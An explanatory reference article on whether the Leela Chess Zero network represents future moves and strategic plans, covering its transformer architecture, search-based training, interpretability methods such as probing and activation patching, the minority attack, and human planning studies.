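# Tactical look-ahead and long-range strategic plans inside game-playing neural networks

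## How does a chess network choose a move?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program built around a neural network. Volunteers wrote it to recreate AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Since 2024, several research groups have examined the inside of Leela's network. They found that in some positions the network represents both the move it is about to play and the move it would play on the turn after that, and that its choice of the first move depends on its representation of the second.

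Human players also make longer-term plans, such as weakening a pawn or bringing their pieces round to the enemy king, and may work at them for fifteen turns. A network that represents its own next turn may or may not have anything like a plan for the next fifteen. To understand what the evidence could show, one needs to know the network's inputs and outputs, what its training rewarded, and whether it carries any information from one turn to the next.

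### Tactics, strategy and the counting of moves

Tactics are short, mostly forced sequences of moves that win material, give mate or avoid loss. In the running example from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 with checkmate. The order matters because there is no mate if White moves the rook first.

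Strategy concerns aims that take longer to reach and can be reached in different ways. In the minority attack, White pushes a pawn to b5 and trades it on c6, which leaves Black with a pawn on c6 that no other pawn can defend. White's pieces then attack that pawn, perhaps for the rest of the game. White can place the rooks before or after the pawn advance, and Black's replies will change the details, but the aim stays the same.

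Older chess programs also separated tactics from strategy in their code. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first account of AlphaZero's chess, describes how the rival program Stockfish worked at the time. A handwritten formula scored features such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. Its scores were reliable only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending, so a special search played those out first. Search handled the tactics, while much of the strategy came from the formula, which contained no plans. A network could likewise use look-ahead for tactics and score positions for much of its strategy, without forming plans.

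Papers on this subject count moves in different ways, which causes confusion. To chess players, a full move is a turn by White plus a turn by Black. Jenner and colleagues use "move" for a single turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. They therefore call the rook's arrival on h4 the "3rd move", although it is only White's second turn. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) follows ordinary chess usage and calls a line of that length a mate in two. A reader who takes "3rd move" to mean the player's third turn will think the network looked twice as far ahead as the experiment showed. Counting in half-moves removes the ambiguity. The present move is half-move 1, the player's next turn is half-move 3, and the player's fifteenth turn in a long plan is half-move 29.

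### From the board to a move

The look-ahead experiments used a Leela network called T82, which is a transformer, the kind of network also used in language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one, and T82 keeps such a list for each of the board's 64 squares. The input for a square includes which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, is on it, along with castling rights, the count towards the fifty-move draw rule, and a fixed table of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. The encoding orients the board so that the player to move is always at the same end. A learned transformation converts this input into 768 numbers per square, called activations, which every later layer revises.

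T82 has 15 layers, and in each of them the squares exchange information through a mechanism called attention. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives the arithmetic for a close relative of T82. Each square's activations yield three vectors, called the query, key and value. The dot product of one square's query with another square's key gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns a square's 64 scores into weights that add up to one, and the square receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the query from g6 strongly matches the key from h4, information stored at h4 flows to g6. Each layer of T82 runs 24 of these attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each square separately.

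Leela's developers added their own component, smolgen, which compresses the whole position into a short vector and uses it to compute an extra score for every pair of squares. The links between squares can then depend on the type of position. For example, distant squares matter less to each other when locked pawns block the board.

Attention suits chess because pieces act at long range. Leela's older networks were convolutional, so at each step a square drew information only from its neighbours. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by Lc0's development team, points out that information about a piece on h8 therefore needed at least seven steps to reach a1. Attention can move it there in one. The team also found that most heads in the transformer follow the moves of one kind of piece. A knight head, for example, links squares a knight's move apart. As a result, the activations on a square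 tend to concern that square, which gives researchers some idea where to look.

After the last layer, the policy head scores the moves. It computes two vectors for every square, one for the square as a starting point and one for the square as a destination. A move's score is the dot product of the starting vector of the square the piece leaves and the destination vector of the square it reaches. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores, with an extra calculation for pawn promotion. The head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The score for a knight move to g6 therefore depends directly on the final activations of only two squares, so the layers have to move any relevant information from the rest of the board to one of them.

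A second output, the value head, uses all 64 squares to estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A third head estimates how long the game will last. All three heads share the same 15 layers.

Newer networks keep this layout. BT4 also has 15 layers, but with 1,024 numbers per square and 32 heads per layer. *Transformer Progress* introduced BT4, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses it as its base network.

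Such a network plays well without search. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the website Lichess that used only a Leela policy network, somewhat smaller than theirs, and earned ratings above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a 191-million-parameter Leela network on 10,000 puzzles. It solved 93.5% when it played the policy head's top move, and 97.2% when the value head rated the position after every legal move and the network played the move with the best rating.

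### How the results of search get into the network

In tournaments Leela surrounds the network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure that explores possible continuations from the current position. For every move in the growing tree, the search stores three quantities: the policy head's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions found beyond that move. Each round starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

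Q + c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet read. Here c is a number that sets how much weight exploration gets. The formula favours moves that have turned out well, and among moves with few visits it favours those the policy head rates highly. The network then reads the new position once. Its policy head supplies probabilities for the next moves, and its value head supplies an estimate, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which the search passes back along the path and averages into each Q. The sign flips at every half-move, since what is good for White is bad for Black. Checkmates and draws get their exact scores from the rules.

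If the policy head gives the knight sacrifice only 5%, the search seldom tries it at first. But those few visits soon reach the rook's checkmate, which raises Q and leads to more visits. If 600 of 800 visits have gone through the knight move by the end, the search has raised the move's probability from 5% to 75%.

Training teaches the network to produce that second number straight away. The target for each move is its share of the visits at the root, the position where the search began. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the general formula for AlphaZero:

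target for a move = N^(1/τ) / sum of N^(1/τ) over all moves

The temperature τ sharpens or flattens the distribution, and with τ = 1 the target is the plain share of visits, 75% in the example. Training adjusts the policy head to match these shares and the value head to predict the final result of the game. The improved network then guides the search in new games, which supply new targets. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. According to Jenner and colleagues, T82 learned from search results that an earlier model had produced, rather than going through this loop itself. The aim is much the same, to train the network to approximate in one evaluation what a search finds with hundreds.

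This training rewards any internal computation that predicts what the search would find. Look-ahead is an obvious candidate, but the training equally rewards a stock of patterns that happen to pick out the same move.

The training targets also contain nothing about later moves. The policy head learns from visit counts at the root, so no target specifies what White should play at half-move 3, let alone half-move 29. If the network represents such moves, it does so because this helped it get half-move 1 right. The value head's target is the result of the game, which lets the network learn strategy indirectly. Positions with weak pawns lose more often, so the value head rates them lower, the search steers away from them, and the policy head learns to copy the search. A network trained this way could play a series of sensible positional moves that fit a long plan without representing any plan.

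### What lasts from one turn to the next

The network computes its activations afresh from the input on each turn and has no memory in which to store an intention for the next one. The original T82 receives the seven preceding positions as well as the current one, but seven half-moves is less than four turns for each player, and the input records only what happened on the board, not what the network computed at the time.

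Even this much history seems to matter little. When Jenner and colleagues replaced the past boards with zeros or copies of the current one, the output mostly stayed about the same, though it changed a lot in some positions for reasons they could not identify. They therefore fine-tuned the network to behave the same way with or without history, and the tuned version was as strong as the original. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original network with the past boards.

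Playing chess well does not require remembering earlier moves, because the position and a few facts about castling, en passant and repetition determine everything that can still happen. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained networks to predict the moves of human players and found that including seven past boards improved the predictions substantially, while increasing the number to 31 brought no significant further gain. Past boards may help partly because players carry plans from turn to turn, but they may also help by revealing players' habits and weaknesses.

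Leela's network therefore has few places to keep a lasting plan. The board can hold part of it, since a white pawn on b5 is visible evidence that a minority attack is under way. The network would have to work out the rest again on every turn.

It is hard to tell from a chess network's moves alone whether it plans ahead. In a famous game against Jan Timman, the grandmaster Nigel Short, playing White, marched his king up a board full of pieces, to h2, g3, f4 and finally g5, to help give mate. Monroe and Chalmers report that their largest network picks White's move at each step, and they present this as a sign of long-term planning. The network trained on self-play games, so it is unlikely to have memorised Short's. But it processed each of the four positions separately, and by the second the king had already set off. The network may reconstruct the whole march each time, or it may only rate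 the king as better placed one square further on. Both would produce the same moves, so only the activations could show which it does.

### Reading and altering the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from the network's activations, such as where the rook will go at half-move 3. If it succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information in a readable form. A powerful enough probe might compute the answer itself, so Jenner and colleagues also trained theirs on a copy of the network with random weights, where any success must come from the probe or the raw input. Even a good probe does not show whether the network uses the information.

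Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular information to choose its move. The researcher runs the network on a position, then on an altered version in which the original best move is no longer good, for example because one pawn is missing. The researcher then runs the original position again, but replaces the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, that square at that layer held information the choice depended on. If the probability doesn't change, the information was elsewhere or in more than one place.

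Ablation is a cruder method, in which a researcher sets a component's contribution to zero and sees what changes. The component can be as small as a single attention weight, of which T82 computes about 1.5 million per position (15 layers × 24 heads × 4,096 pairs of squares). Zero can be an unnatural value for a component, so a large effect is stronger evidence that the component matters when zeroing comparable components has little effect.

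In steering, a researcher finds a direction in the activations that is associated with a property such as king safety, adds a multiple of it while the network is running, and checks whether the choice of move changes. Sandmann and colleagues use steering to make the network more or less cautious. A change in the move shows that the direction can influence play, but not that the network relies on it in normal use.

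Researchers often measure the effects of patching and ablation in log odds. The odds of a move are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. If patching lowers its log odds by 1.88, its odds fall to e^(−1.88), or about 0.15, and its probability falls to 0.15 / 1.15, or roughly 13%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to only about 58%, so it would usually remain the network's first choice.

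## What is a long-range plan, and how could one be recognised in a network?

The minority attack can serve as a standard case of a strategic plan because chess writers have fully described its aim, its usual moves and the defences against it. Anyone who suspects that a network plans as people do should be able to say what its activations would contain midway through a minority attack, and how they would differ from those of a network that plays good moves one at a time.

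### The minority attack in two games

The plan is used in the Carlsbad pawn structure, which usually comes from the Queen's Gambit Declined opening. White has no c-pawn and Black has no e-pawn. On White's left, White has two pawns (a and b) against Black's three (a, b and c), which gives the attack its name. Black's three pawns are on a7, b7 and c6, and a fourth is on d5.

White pushes the b-pawn to b4 and then to b5, where it attacks Black's pawn on c6. If White captures that pawn and Black recaptures with the b-pawn, Black is left with a weak pawn on c6. White's rooks can attack it down the c-file, the column of squares from c1 to c8, and it can't easily advance because White's pawn on d4 guards the next square. If Black captures on b5 instead, the pawn on d5 loses its support and becomes the target.

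*The Minority Attack* (Davies, 2009) gives two complete games with the plan, and they differ a good deal. In one, Robert Byrne, playing White against Erich Eliskases in 1952, pushed a pawn to b4 on move 14 and to b5 on move 18, then captured on c6 on move 23. He put a rook on the c-file only after that. He twice declined to take the c6 pawn because doing so would have given Black counterplay. He then exchanged queens to end that counterplay, fixed a second target on the other side of the board, and took the pawn on move 51. If b4 is half-move 1, b5 is half-move 9, the capture on c6 is half-move 19 and the win of the pawn is half-move 75.

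Against Lhamsuren Myagmarsuren in 1967, Samuel Reshevsky played b4 on move 12 but did not play b5 until move 25, which is half-move 27 on the same count. In between, he put one rook on b1 and the other on c2, and moved a knight from d2 to e2 via b3 and c1. The resulting weakness was also different. Black had moved his b-pawn to b6, so he had to recapture on c6 with a rook, and his weak pawn was on d5 rather than on the c-file. Reshevsky took it on move 31, and Black resigned two moves later.

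In both games, therefore, White wanted a black pawn that no other black pawn could defend and that White's pieces could attack. This goal is more abstract than "a weak pawn on c6". The timing depended on tactics. Davies points out that Byrne could not play b5 on move 15 because his bishop might have ended up on b5 with no retreat, and that Reshevsky could not play it on move 19 because Black would have answered by advancing a pawn to c5.

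Black also has a real choice of replies. Markos (2024), in *The Winning Academy 28*, sets out four defences:

- exchange three pairs of bishops and knights and put the last knight on d6, where it guards b5
- answer b5 by pushing the c-pawn to c5, accepting a weak d-pawn in return for play against White's own weakened squares
- capture on b5 and advance the a-pawn, which then has no white pawn in its way
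- accept the weak pawn on c6 but trade down to queens and rooks, or at least to an endgame in which White has no knight, since a single weakness is often not enough to lose

Davies writes that Black ends up with a pawn weakness whatever he does, but Markos judges Black slightly better in one game where the third defence was available. Lichess' *The Main Plans In The Carlsbad Structure* gives a fifth option: Black can sometimes meet b4 by putting a pawn on b5, which blocks the attack before it starts.

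The knight sacrifice on g6 followed by mate on h4 can be written out in full as three half-moves, but no such list exists for the minority attack. Myagmarsuren had 13 turns between b4 and b5. Even with only two sensible moves each time, he would have had 2^13 = 8,192 possible sequences of replies, before counting Reshevsky's own alternatives. Reshevsky can't have had a particular line in mind at move 12 and followed it to move 25, so he must have had an aim and found the moves as he went along.

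White can also drop the aim. The Carlsbad structure supports at least two other plans, which are to put a knight on e5 and attack the king, or to advance a pawn to e4 in the centre. Lichess' *Mastering Mini-games* describes a game in which Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion, put a rook on b1 as if to begin a minority attack, then switched to the central advance and beat Paul Keres. An observer could not have known from the rook move alone which plan Botvinnik was following, or whether he had decided yet.

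### How far ahead do players look?

The minority attack takes 27 half-moves or more, far beyond what strong players normally calculate. The evidence on how much they calculate goes back to Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and international chess player. Between 1938 and 1943 he showed players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. His subjects ranged from amateurs to grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. According to the preface of de Groot (1978), *Thought and Choice in Chess*, he had expected masters to choose better moves and calculate deeper than weaker players, but only their moves were better.

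De Groot argued that masters recognise a position as one of a type, and that each type brings with it aims and methods that have worked before. A weaker player has to work these out from scratch, if he can. Much of this knowledge is intuitive, meaning that the player can use it but can't fully explain it. On this account, a master who reaches the Carlsbad structure remembers the minority attack rather than discovering it by calculation, and then calculates whether b5 works yet.

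Critics objected that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in depth. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels. He used one of de Groot's positions and a 30-minute time limit.

| Level | Mean rating | Mean depth (half-moves) | Positions considered | Different first moves considered |
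|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2317 | 5.0 | 58.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 2101 | 4.6 | 58.3 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 1903 | 3.7 | 56.8 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 1699 | 2.9 | 33.9 | 4.8 |

Average depth therefore differs only slightly with rating, by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 points. The deepest line any master calculated was 14 half-moves, while a class A player calculated the deepest of all, at 23. The masters also spent less time on their first look at the position, when players note possible plans and threats before calculating anything. They averaged 1.1 minutes, against 4.2 for class B players. That fits de Groot's account fairly well.

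Among the strongest players, greater skill may even go with shallower search. Gobet cites work by Pertti Saariluoma in which masters, given tactical positions and ten minutes, searched 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves, while an international master and a grandmaster searched 23 positions to an average depth of 3.6. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports similar evidence from real games, in which a top grandmaster lost only a little strength when he played half a dozen grandmasters at once, with much less time to calculate.

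More recent work has used simpler games, where researchers can estimate depth from players' moves rather than from what players say. In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a search model to people's choices. The model repeatedly picks a promising position, tries every legal move from it and scores the results, until a random rule ends the search. They found that depth increased with expertise. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses the same data to model an expert. Its model uses the average of 636 rounds of this procedure, which corresponds to looking about five moves deep.

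People don't seem to look further ahead than they need to. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. For each group of puzzles, people's first attempts best matched the planning model with just enough depth to solve that group.

None of these experiments measured strategic planning itself. The best move in Gobet's position was a capture that wins by force, so his players had something to calculate. In four-in-a-row, too, depth means the length of the lines a player considers. Saariluoma and Michael Hohlfeld dealt with longer plans in *Apperception in Chess Players' Long-Range Planning* (1994). By "apperception" they mean the way a player's concepts organise what he sees, so that only certain pieces and moves enter his thinking about the plan. This is close to de Groot's idea that the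 type of position suggests the aim.

Long plans may also be less common in master games than in textbooks. *The Longest Plan In Chess*, a Chess.com article, calls it a popular myth that grandmasters routinely see dozens of moves ahead. *Mastering Mini-games* complains that almost every strategy book covers the minority attack, although it is a very specific idea, and ranks it third among White's plans in the pawn structure where it arises. The post adds that White won its three model games fairly easily because the opponent did not know how to counter the plan. Authors choose such games because the plan is easy to see when nobody interferes with it. Against a well-prepared opponent, White may have to change plans several times. A network that learns by self-play always faces an opponent with the same knowledge, so it probably sees few minority attacks proceed unopposed from b4 to the win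 of the pawn.

### What counts as a plan?

To find plans in a network, researchers need a definition that rules some things out. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of AlphaZero, broadly defines a plan as "a deliberate sequence of actions optimizing for one or more relevant concepts", where "deliberate" means that there is an underlying reason for the actions. The concept might be control of the board or the capture of a particular piece. This definition sets no minimum length and doesn't separate strategy from tactics. The minority attack fits it, with the weak pawn as the concept, but so does the knight sacrifice if checkmate or an exposed king counts as a concept.

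An older approach was to write plans into the program. David Wilkins's PARADISE (1980) used a large set of hand-written rules to recognise patterns in a position and assemble a plan from them. A plan could give White's first move and then, depending on Black's reply, either a further move or a goal such as getting a rook safely to a certain square. The program then searched a small tree of tens or hundreds of positions to check that the plan worked, and it analysed a position from scratch only when the plan ran out. The plan is easy to identify because the program stores it as data that anyone can read. However, PARADISE worked on tactically sharp positions, and its plans were for combinations that win by force, some of them 19 half-moves long.

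More recent programs learn readable rules from games. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, define a tactic as a logical rule that matches certain positions and suggests a move. For a fork, the rule finds a move after which the piece attacks two enemy pieces at once. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, call such rules strategies and learn them from 1,297 moves by beginners. This report would still call them tactics, because each rule uses one position to suggest one move. The same paper also describes learned programs that guide an agent round a grid and can contain loops and conditions. Such a program could in principle express a minority attack: improve the pieces until b5 works, then play b5, then attack whichever pawn is weak. We shouldn't expect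 a neural network to store anything so tidy, but the example shows that a plan, unlike a single rule, includes a condition that holds over many turns and an instruction for what to do when it changes.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, has a formal version of this idea. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced it in 1999 under the name of options. An option has three parts:

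- a starting set I, the positions in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy π, which chooses moves while the option lasts
- a stopping condition β(s), the probability that the option ends on reaching position s

For the minority attack, the initiation set I would contain Carlsbad positions in which White can prepare b5. The policy π would choose among preparatory moves, b5 and the later attack on the pawn. The termination probability β would be 0 while the attack was still promising, and 1 once White had won the pawn or Black had found a good defence. The definition allows for flexible move orders and free replies, since π gives a move for every position instead of a fixed list. But it describes behaviour over time and does not require the agent to represent an aim, so a bundle of habits that happens to produce a-pawn, b-pawn and rook moves in Carlsbad positions would also qualify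 as an option.

The philosopher Michael Bratman put more weight on commitment. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to do something does not constantly reconsider whether to do it. They have to work out how to do it, and they rule out actions that would conflict with it. Plans are usually partial at first, with the details filled in later. This describes Reshevsky at move 12 rather well. Having settled on b5, he could think about where the rooks should go and dismiss moves that would make b5 impossible.

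Bratman argued that people need to commit to plans because they have limited time and must coordinate what they do now with what they will do later. Leela's network uses the same amount of computation on every position, whatever it concluded the turn before, so a stored intention would not save it any work. Sutton and his colleagues proved a related result: an agent that drops an option whenever another has a higher value does at least as well as one that always carries options through, provided its values are correct. A network that decides afresh on every turn can therefore still have a plan, if it keeps returning to the same aim while there are still good reasons for it.

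One could also recognise strategies from the course of the game, without looking inside the player. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (Banaee and Lowry, 2026) scores each position on seven qualities, including material, mobility, control of the centre and pressure on enemy pieces. A strategy such as a king attack is a region in this space, and the program recognises it when the game stays inside the region for several moves and heads towards its centre. In a 1962 game between Mikhail Tal and Hans-Joachim Hecht, White's position stayed in the king-attack region for three consecutive moves after move 15, in agreement with expert commentary. The researchers tested the method on two games and set the region boundaries by hand. A more basic limitation for recognising plans is that a player who improved the position a little each turn, with no attack in mind, could trace the same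 path.

### Length and abstraction

Banaee and Lowry remark that chess literature often confuses strategy with tactics. This is partly because people use "long-range" to mean two things. One is the horizon, the number of half-moves between the present move and the event the player is working towards. The other is how abstract the aim is, meaning how many different positions would achieve it.

A plan can have a long horizon without an abstract aim. PARADISE's combination of 19 half-moves has a concrete aim, and each step depends on the one before. Byrne's queen exchange took only three half-moves, but it had the more abstract aim of taking away Black's counterplay, which Byrne could have done in other ways. The minority attack has both a long horizon and an abstract aim, as does a plan to bring the pieces round to the enemy king in most cases.

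Van Reek, Uiterwijk and van den Herik divide chess planning by range. Short-term planning is mostly tactics, medium-range planning is what players call positional play, and long-term planning is usually assumed to need a human to recognise the strategic patterns. This division describes typical games reasonably well, but it could mislead when applied to networks because it suggests that a network which looked far enough ahead would arrive at strategy. If researchers found that Leela represented its move at half-move 29 of a forced mate, that would be impressive look-ahead but very little evidence about whether it represents strategic plans such as the minority attack. Equally, a network might represent an abstract aim, such as "Black will have a weak pawn", just before capturing on c6, as part of a plan only two half-moves long.

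### Five tests for a plan inside a network

The definitions above suggest five things to look for. The arrangement is this reference's own. It combines the long-run concepts in Schut and colleagues' definition, the flexibility of options, and the persistence that Bratman describes. It also adds the requirement that the aim should affect play.

1. The network represents long-run features of the position. For the minority attack the obvious one is a black pawn that no other black pawn can defend, and a probe should be able to read from the activations whether Black has one. Since the input already contains the position of every pawn, the probe has to do clearly better on the trained network than on one with random weights.

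2. The network uses those features when it chooses moves. Suppose Black has a weak pawn on c6, and a researcher removes the network's representation of that weakness. The network should become less likely to put a rook on the c-file, while its choice in a position with a forced mate should stay about the same. A network that only rates positions, and has no plans, could pass this test and test 1.

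3. The network represents a future configuration that different move orders can reach. Until White plays b5 and the pawns are traded, the weakness does not exist yet, so the network would have to represent it in advance. It should do so in much the same way whether White is about to push the pawn to b5 straight away and bring a rook to the c-file later, as Byrne did, or to bring up the rooks before playing b5, as Reshevsky did. A probe could cheat here by recognising the Carlsbad structure, in which Black often gets a weak pawn sooner or later. The telling comparison is between positions with the same pawns, where the minority attack is right in one and the central advance in the other.

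4. The network keeps the aim over successive turns until circumstances change. Reshevsky had twelve turns between b4 and b5, and on one of them he made a quiet pawn move to h3 that would fit almost any plan. The aim should be readable on that turn too. It should fade if Black gets a knight to d6 and the attack no longer works, even though the pawns have not moved. Without that second half the test would be too easy, because pawn structures change slowly and anything the network computes from them will tend to last.

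5. When a researcher alters the aim inside the network, several later moves change in a coherent way. If the weak pawn gives way to the central advance, White's next few moves should include preparations for e4. The Lichess guide explains that White usually wants a knight on e2 and a pawn on f3 first, so that White can recapture with the f-pawn and keep two pawns side by side in the centre. If the alteration only makes the network push the pawn to e4 at once, the researcher has probably found a preference for that move and not a plan.

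Test 5 is awkward to run on Leela because a change made inside the network on one turn is gone by the next. Repeating the change every turn would push the network constantly in one direction, and even a crude push can produce a series of similar moves. Better evidence would come from a single forward pass, if changing the aim also changed what the network represents about half-moves 3, 5 and 7. Without that evidence, the order of the moves can help, since a plan would put f3 before e4 and a simple bias toward central pawn moves might not.

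Requiring every plan to pass all five tests would be too strict. Botvinnik may have changed his mind after putting the rook on b1, but he would still have had a plan until then. A network that found a sensible long-range aim on one turn and a better one on the next would do badly on test 4, but could still be planning. Tests 3 and 5 are harder to do without, because together they distinguish an aim from a forecast. A network playing Black might represent the coming weak pawn as clearly as one playing White, but as something to prevent. A probe would find the same future configuration in both. Strengthening that representation should make White more likely to play b5, and Black more likely to put a knight on d6 or choose one of the other defences.

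## What shows that Leela looks ahead, and how far?

In many chess positions, a network can find a good move without looking ahead, so the move is weak evidence that it did. Jenner and colleagues therefore first had to collect positions where a network that doesn't look ahead would choose badly, and how they selected them affects what their results mean.

### Selecting the puzzles

They began with about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three half-moves. To weed out the easy ones they used a second network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters against T82's 109 million. A puzzle stayed in the set if:

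- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of 10% or less
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%

The condition on the reply keeps the line forced. If Black had two good answers to the knight move to g6, White's move at half-move 3 would depend on which one Black chose, so there would be no single future move to look for in the network.

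About 22,500 puzzles passed the selection, or 2.5% of the original set. Many involve sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before the selection. In an online post about the work, Jenner and colleagues say the effects were noisy and often small until they removed the puzzles that the weak network could solve. They also say the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, so the results don't describe how Leela chooses most of its moves.

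The altered positions for activation patching also came from comparing the two networks. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates that differed from the original by an extra pawn, a missing pawn or a piece on a different square. They kept a candidate if it cut T82's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly changed Little Demon 2's probability for it. They threw out candidates that greatly improved the player's position, since these often put the enemy queen where the player could take it. From the rest, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's output least. In the running example, the change is on h6, between the rook's future square and the black king. It blocks the rook's mate, but the knight's move to g6 looks as natural as before.

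### The square of the next turn

Each patch covered one square in one layer. In the early layers, only the altered square had a large effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the effect was largest on g6, where the policy head reads the score for the knight's move. Both results were predictable from the architecture. In the middle layers, though, the important square was h4, where the rook will land at half-move 3.

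Patching the target square of half-move 3 at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle, and these averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because the target square was chosen in advance, while the comparison square was picked afterwards for having the largest effect.

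The effects vary a lot around the average. Erik Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that they tend to be large when they appear, but that some puzzles show none, even after the filtering. He and his colleagues could explain away the ones they checked by hand, though he granted that this might not convince anyone else.

Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because a network that failed to find Black's best reply would not rate White's first move any lower.

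### How the information reaches g6

If the choice depends on information at h4, some part of the network has to carry it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of T82's 360 attention heads, one at a time. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the strongest of this head's 4,096 links runs from the target square of half-move 3 to the target square of half-move 1 (from h4 to g6 in the example).

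They then set this one attention weight to zero and left everything else unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. In the puzzles with large drops, the choice of move depends heavily on a single link between two squares, and the obvious reason for that link is the rook's future move. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so either the information also takes other routes or look-ahead matters less there.

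The network also has to work out what the rook would achieve on h4. To test this, the researchers used heads that follow the moves of one kind of piece. They identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When a rook was due to move at half-move 3, they cut the links in the rook heads that carry information out of its future square, except the link to its present square. The network could then still represent the move but not what the rook would attack afterwards. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or cutting the links from a random square, had little effect. The test used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond half-move 3, so that there was something further to work out.

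All these effects are weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. For L12H12 the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one link. The head may have a different function in those positions. The clearest evidence for look-ahead therefore comes from one kind of tactic, in which the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player strikes elsewhere.

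### Reading half-move 3 from the activations

The patching results show that h4 matters, but they don't show that the network represents the rook's move there. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. They modelled it on the way L12H12 computes its attention scores, and gave it the target square of half-move 1. For every square y on the board it computes

score of y = h_yᵀ · M · h_g6

where h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y, h_g6 is the same list for the target square of half-move 1 (g6 in the example), and M is a matrix that the probe learns. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12 it picked the right target square for half-move 3 in 92% of cases. On a copy of T82 with random weights, the same kind of probe managed 15%.

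The comparison with a random network rules out the possibility that the probe solves the puzzles by itself. It does less to rule out the possibility that the probe guesses later moves from the current position and the first move. A random network scrambles the board, so a simple probe has trouble recovering even where the pieces stand. Someone with a clear view of the board who knows that White's knight is going to g6 might well guess that the rook comes next. Part of the 92% could come from such guesses.

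*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline to study a different kind of network, an image generator fine-tuned on pictures of chess puzzles. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, in this case the puzzle board with the best move's starting square in blue and its destination in red. The training pictures showed only this first move. The researchers then trained probes to find the squares of the opponent's reply and of the player's following turn, leaving out any squares that earlier moves had used. The scores are average precision, which would be 100 if the probe always ranked the right squares above all others.

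| What the probe receives | Half-move 2 | Half-move 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful (chance) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| A description of the board | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| The board and the true first move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| The image model before chess training | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| The image model after chess training | 47.8 | 47.1 |

The chess-trained model contains extra information about the next two half-moves, and with 3,679 test puzzles the gains of 7.0 and 5.7 points are well outside the margin of error. But a probe given only the board and the first move achieves most of the same score. These figures don't apply directly to T82, which plays chess much better, and average precision is a different measure from accuracy. Still, the same baseline would be worth running on T82 because it would show how much of the 92% requires look-ahead.

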